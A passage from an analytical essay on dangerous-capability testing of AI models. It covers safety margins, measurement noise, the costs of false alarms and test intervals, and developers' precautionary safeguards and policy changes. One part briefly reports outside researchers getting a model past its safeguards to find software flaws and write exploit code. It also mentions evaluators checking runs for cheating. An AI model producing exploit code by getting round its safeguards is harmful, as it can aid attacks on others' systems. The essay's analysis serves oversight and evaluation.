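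Expert judgement can draw on evidence that no test captures, but its estimates may be very uncertain. METR used internal information to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the earlier rate was ninefold a year, that interval means 3.1 to 7.1 doublings over nine months. Outsiders can't easily narrow it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

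### More tasks or more frequent tests

A developer with money for more testing can add tasks or test more often. The table uses the earlier worked example with ninefold yearly growth, a forecast error of 0.4 doublings, and unrelated tasks on which the model scores 40% and gains 5 percentage points per doubling.

| Tasks in the test | Measurement noise | Margin, tests every 6 months | Margin, tests every 3 months |
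|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4 doublings | 7.1 doublings | 6.3 doublings |
| 100 | 1.0 doublings | 6.4 doublings | 5.6 doublings |
| 200 | 0.7 doublings | 6.0 doublings | 5.2 doublings |
| 500 | 0.4 doublings | 5.7 doublings | 4.9 doublings |

A developer that runs 50 tasks every six months can double its yearly runs by using 100 tasks or by testing every three months. These help about equally, since it needs a margin of 6.4 doublings with the extra tasks and 6.3 with the shorter interval. If it already runs 50 tasks every three months, adding tasks helps more. Going to 100 tasks reduces the margin to 5.6 doublings, while testing every six weeks reduces it only to 5.9. With 500 tasks, little noise is left to remove, so a shorter interval helps more.

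Extra tasks may also take less staff time than extra rounds. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because of set-up, breakdowns and checks for cheating. A larger test adds to the checking but doesn't repeat the set-up. But someone has to write the new tasks, and writing 500 unrelated break-in tasks would be a lot of work.

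Faster growth favours a shorter interval between tests. At 81-fold growth a year, testing on 500 tasks every six months requires a margin of 8.1 doublings, slightly more than the 7.9 required when testing on 50 tasks every three months.

The difficulty of the new tasks matters as much as their number. On the S-shaped curve above, a model that scores 95% on 50 easy tasks might score 50% on 50 harder ones. The developer would need about 260 of the easy tasks to measure the model as precisely as the 50 harder ones would allow.

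## The cost of false alarms and of frequent testing

A developer that lowers its warning line will miss fewer dangerous models but raise more false alarms. If a model becomes dangerous at 50 break-ins out of 100, a warning line of 20 may lead the developer to build safeguards long before anyone needs them. With a line of 45, a single score that is low by chance could hide a model that is already dangerous. In the margin formula, this trade-off depends on z, the number of standard deviations of random error that the developer allows for. The developer can choose z by comparing the harm a false alarm would do with the harm a miss would do.

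### When a warning justifies action

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given all the evidence. A developer that adds safeguards to a harmless model pays C_f, the cost of a false alarm. One that leaves a dangerous model without them pays C_m, the cost of a miss beyond what the safeguards would have cost. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C_f and waiting costs p × C_m. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

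p > C_f ÷ (C_f + C_m)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when p exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. For a model just under the warning line, this threshold gives a z of about 1.67, close to the 1.645 in the earlier worked example. A z of 1.645 implies that a miss is only about 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which seems low if the miss could lead to a biological attack.

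The table shows how the required margin changes, assuming ninefold yearly growth and tests every six months. The last column uses the noisier 50-task test from the previous section.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Act when p exceeds | z | Margin, precise test | Margin, 50-task test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 4.8% | 1.67 | 5.5 doublings | 7.1 doublings |
| 100 times | 1% | 2.33 | 5.9 doublings | 8.1 doublings |
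| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 3.09 | 6.2 doublings | 9.2 doublings |

If a miss is 50 times as harmful, the margin grows by only 0.7 doublings when the test is precise, but by 2.1 when it is noisy. Precise tests are therefore more useful to a developer that fears a very harmful miss. These figures assume that errors follow a bell curve even in extreme cases. Large errors are probably more common than a bell curve implies, so a z of 3.09 may not reduce the chance of a miss to one in 1,000.

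The rule also shows when a test result shouldn't change the developer's decision. Suppose 2% of the models that a developer tests are dangerous, and the test detects 90% of those but raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless models. The probability that a model is dangerous is then 27% after a warning and 0.2% after a clean result. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act on a warning, even though nearly three in four warnings are false. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, even the 0.2% risk after a clean result is too high, so the developer should add safeguards whatever the test shows.

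### False alarms across many tests

A developer that tests for five dangers four times a year runs 20 tests. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance is lower if the errors tend to occur together, for example because the same faulty set-up affects several tests.

To bring the yearly chance of at least one false alarm down to 5%, the developer would have to cut each test's false alarm rate to 0.26%. It could do this by raising every warning line by about 1.2 standard deviations of measurement noise, which would use up 1.6 doublings of the safety margin on the 50-task test.

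Another option is to confirm each warning with a second, independent test. A harmless model would then set off both tests only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of a confirmed false alarm in a year would be about 5%. But if each test detects a dangerous model 90% of the time, both will detect it only 81% of the time, so the share of dangerous models missed rises from 10% to 19%. A developer can limit this harm by restricting the model immediately after the first warning and saving more expensive measures for after the second.

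### What an early warning costs in time

The 46-fold margin in the worked example has to cover a bad case, so in a good case the warning comes very early. At ninefold yearly growth, a 46-fold increase takes 21 months. If the testers had seen everything the model could do and the score was accurate, the developer could finish its safeguards in three months and run them for another 18 before they were needed. If the fivefold elicitation gap was real, the warning would come about 12 months before the danger.

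How much is lost in those extra months depends on the response. Blocking questions about dangerous viruses for 18 months does far less damage than pausing all training for as long. If a miss causes a loss of 1,000 units, a safeguard that causes a loss of one unit is worth adding when p exceeds 0.1%, while a pause that causes a loss of 100 units is worth it only when p exceeds 9%, assuming that either would prevent the 1,000-unit loss. This is a reason to have several warning lines, with the least disruptive safeguards at the lowest and a pause at the highest.

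### The best interval between rounds

Testing has its own cost, which limits how often a developer should do it. Suppose a round costs K, models cross a danger threshold λ times a year on average, and undetected danger costs d a year. If rounds are T years apart, the developer pays for 1/T of them each year. A crossing comes on average halfway between two rounds, so it goes undetected for T/2 years. The yearly cost is:

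cost = K ÷ T + λ × d × T ÷ 2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

T = √(2K ÷ (λ × d))

If a round of testing costs 1 unit, one crossing happens each year, and undetected danger costs 50 units a year, the best interval between rounds is 0.2 years, or 2.4 months.

| Interval | Yearly cost of testing | Yearly cost of undetected danger | Total |
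|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 2.1 | 14.1 |
| 2.4 months | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 months | 4 | 6.3 | 10.3 |
| 6 months | 2 | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| 12 months | 1 | 25 | 26 |

Intervals of 2.4 and three months cost almost the same, so the developer doesn't need exact figures. It can also work backwards from an existing rule to find the costs that would justify it. With one crossing a year, testing every six months is best only if a year of undetected danger costs no more than eight rounds of tests. That limit seems far too low for the dangers that companies test for. A six-month rule makes more sense if crossings are rare, or if the developer also tests before each release.

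The formula partly supports spacing tests by effective compute. If progress is twice as fast and crossings happen twice as often, the best interval falls from 2.4 months to 1.7. A compute rule would halve the interval to 1.2 months, which is right if undetected danger also becomes twice as harmful, for instance because models move further past the threshold each month.

These results assume that crossings come at a steady average rate, every round detects any danger, the developer responds at once, and harm builds up evenly. If each round has a 50% chance of detecting the danger, the best interval in the example falls to 1.4 months. That figure applies only if a later round can detect a danger that an earlier one missed.

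Harm may also accelerate, as more people learn to misuse a model or as it gains access to more systems. If total harm grows with the square of the time since the crossing, the best interval is the cube root of 3K ÷ (2λc), where c is the harm done in the first year. With c at 50 units, as before, the interval lengthens to 3.7 months because little harm occurs in the first few weeks. But if the harm in the first month is the same as before and accelerates from there, the interval shortens to 1.6 months.

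Neither interval protects against a catastrophe that could happen on the first day. For that, the developer needs a safety margin wide enough for a round of testing to detect the precursor while the model is still harmless. Delay then does little harm until the margin runs out, so the best interval is close to the longest one that still leaves time to respond.

### What testing and safeguards have cost

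Companies have described the work that testing requires without giving a total. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) calls trials that compare people using a model with people using a search engine time-intensive. Realistic virtual environments require some of the most engineering work, and staff have to check by hand how a model uses its tools when a task involves the open internet.

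OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives an idea of how much expert time testing takes. Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with the model, two virologists spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from it, and 19 scientists with doctorates took one of the tests for comparison. Those hours are few, so most of the cost probably lies in designing the tests and keeping them working. For example, while SecureBio, a testing organisation, was running some of its questions, the product apparently changed and began to answer after one short step of reasoning. Its scores on those questions fell below those of an older model, o3.

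Safeguards also burden users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) set to block almost all biology questions and send them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut rerouted biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests. Many of the blocked requests had been ordinary, such as asking for help understanding a lab result. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists still couldn't use the model for their research.

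Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in cybersecurity. The company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch. The August change to the biology classifier suggests a way to shrink such a margin. A classifier that better distinguishes harmless from harmful requests can block fewer harmless ones without letting more harmful ones through, just as a more accurate capability test needs a narrower margin.

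A false alarm from outside the company can be more disruptive. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

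Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the alarm was false, but comparing the model with weaker ones was a sensible check, and other researchers could repeat it. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, so the alarm continued to affect users after it had ended.

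### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic made its first major precautionary decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards although it had not determined whether the model had reached the danger threshold. That threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 at some related test tasks. Anthropic said it might remove the stricter safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

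The safeguards included classifiers to detect weapons-related requests in real time, and rewards for outsiders who found ways around them. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. One limited how fast data could leave the computers storing the weights, so that stealing such a large file would take longer and be easier to notice. The company said acting early let it develop and refine these measures before it needed them.

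Later tests did not settle whether Opus 4 had needed the stricter safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months later the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. Anthropic called the results of its laboratory research ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

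OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Earlier models were already close to that threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together move a model past it.

ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed. It did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, although all of them beat the average human score. It corrected laboratory protocols better than any earlier OpenAI model, but scored below the median expert. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. A score of four out of ten has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so this result alone is weak evidence. The outside experts thought the model could save trained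 researchers days of work, but they also found mistakes that could set a user with some experience back by months.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and added always-on classifiers and monitors of the model's reasoning. It also had experts review suspicious requests, according to Fortune (2025). The article quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that a release without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible".

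Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review on the AI Lab Watch blog, found that the model performed much like o3, which OpenAI had released without treating as High. If so, OpenAI either raised a false alarm in July or should have acted sooner. Its argument about small steps makes the second more likely, because a developer that reacts only to large jumps would never have had a good time to act. OpenAI used the same reasoning for GPT-5 the next month, again without definitive evidence.

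The 2026 cases give clearer support for caution. By August, Anthropic's tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift" in biology, meaning abilities the user could not get elsewhere. If no earlier model had crossed the threshold, the safeguards for Opus 4 came about a year early, well within the 21 months that a 46-fold margin might produce. Anthropic had a year's practice with such safeguards before it released a model that clearly needed them, though this doesn't prove that Opus 4 was dangerous.

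In cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy makes it much less likely that OpenAI's August warning about Astra was a false alarm, but it does not show that the model could break into a company with active defenders.

### Why Anthropic gave up fixed thresholds

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic assumed that a model would cross a recognisable line. The company would then add safeguards and use its test results to persuade governments and competitors to act too. By February 2026, when it replaced the policy, it had instead found a wide "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high either.

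The company still protected its own models in this zone, but it had a harder time persuading others because it could not show them that the danger was real. Karnofsky expected the zone to last a long time and thought a developer that paused alone during it would mostly seem to be "crying wolf". Competitors might then find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

The safeguards at the next level were also much more demanding. Staff generally understood the old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers once models reached certain capabilities in weapons or AI research. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The research institute RAND had called the strongest form of such security "currently not possible".

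This affected the tests as well. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these lines, it would have to stop or slow down. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, but thought the company had not made unreasonable decisions as a result. When false alarms are very disruptive, that can justify a higher warning line, but it can also bias the people who decide whether a model has reached it.

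The cost rule can account for Anthropic's fear of acting alone. If competitors would soon release equally dangerous models, a pause by one company would prevent only part of the harm. Suppose a pause would prevent harm worth 1,000 times its cost if every company joined, but only a tenth of that if one company paused alone. The probability of danger needed to justify a pause then rises from 0.1% to 1%. But every company can make this argument, and together they may all continue at a level of risk that none of them would accept for the industry.

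### The critics' case and the reply

Critics objected that Anthropic had dropped its commitment just as the danger was becoming real. One commenter on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought models were only now becoming risky enough to worry about. On this view, Anthropic should have announced that its old commitments were being triggered and that no company could tell whether its models were safe, and then called for government action or an agreement among developers.

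In a second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected most to the lack of any condition that a model must meet before release. Anthropic itself judges whether its argument for a model's safety is strong enough. Mowshowitz also feared that the company would stop maintaining the practical ability to pause. Mowshowitz objected less strongly that reports every three to six months seemed too infrequent when new models came every two months, and accepted that the separate analysis for each significantly more capable model largely addresses this.

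GovAI also thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, while a report in which Anthropic admitted high risk and still justified release would get less attention. But GovAI had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, since the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them. GovAI preferred an honest policy to a commitment that Anthropic would not keep.

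Karnofsky similarly replied that the old thresholds distorted the company's risk assessments, and that staff can report risks more honestly when a bad result doesn't automatically stop development. He said Anthropic's existing safeguards would stay in place. He accepted that Anthropic might be right to pause alone in some future circumstances, but he did not trust anyone to define them in advance. He also thought it better to change the policy early than to abandon it at the last moment.

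That moment came within the year. GovAI explains that the threshold for AI-accelerated research that Anthropic met in autumn 2026 uses the same measure as the old policy's highest research threshold. As Karnofsky read the old policy, this would probably have required a long pause. Anthropic instead chose a 14-day wait and a training delay of at least six weeks. The critics were therefore right that the change removed a major constraint shortly before it would have applied. It is much less certain that the constraint would have held, because the company could have changed its policy then too.

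The change left some margins in place. Anthropic committed to keep its existing safeguards against the weapons risks that led to the Opus 4 decision, whatever its competitors do. It gave up the margin mainly for more advanced capabilities, where the safeguards were most expensive and a missed danger could do the most harm.

### Margins based on estimated risk

Some researchers would replace fixed capability lines with estimates of risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung make a similar proposal, in which companies first state how much risk they would accept. A developer would estimate risk from its test results, forecasts, expert judgement and the strength of its safeguards, and act when the estimate was too high. It could give more weight to a danger that might kill millions than to one that would mostly cost money, even if its test results were equally inconclusive for both.

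Anthropic found in 2024 that putting numbers on possible harms helped it decide which to test for first. It acknowledged that using test results fixed in advance as thresholds can be "somewhat crude or arbitrary", but saw an advantage in a clear line, which makes it harder for people under commercial pressure to relax the standard. By contrast, a risk estimate has many inputs, and a developer that wants to release a model can adjust any of them.

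The estimates are also hard to check. To show from experience, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 clean results come from a dangerous model, a developer would need about 3,000 clean rounds without a miss. No developer will ever have that many rounds on comparable models, so estimates near 0.1% must rest mostly on judgement. They are still useful for comparing dangers and choosing between safeguards, but outsiders can hold a developer to a fixed warning line.

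### The case for stopping instead

Others think that no safety margin is enough unless governments limit AI development directly. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that "if-then commitments are dead", because no clear tests exist to trigger them and no company or country has really bound itself to act. The commenter preferred measures that take effect immediately, such as legal liability for harm caused by AI or a ban on new data centres. The cost rule leads to a similar conclusion if a miss could mean human extinction, because the probability of danger that justifies action becomes so low that no clean test result can bring the estimated probability below it.

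*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* takes a position between the two, arguing that very good policies would in effect require a much longer pause if making AI systems safe turned out to be extremely difficult, and that such a pause is easier to achieve with good safety standards and strong evidence of danger. Karnofsky similarly argued that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point implied by Anthropic's original policy, because the earlier pause would have kept researchers from studying more capable models while preventing almost no catastrophic risk.

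The commenter who called for immediate limits would also have preferred to stop later than 2023, at roughly the capabilities expected in early 2027. But governments were nowhere near ready to coordinate a pause by then, so the commenter wanted them to stop as soon as they could.

Under the margin formula, a slower response to a warning requires a much larger margin. In the worked example, the margin is 46-fold if the response is safeguards that take three months to build, but about 2,000-fold if it is an international pause that takes two years to negotiate. At ninefold yearly growth, the warning would then have to come three and a half years before the danger.
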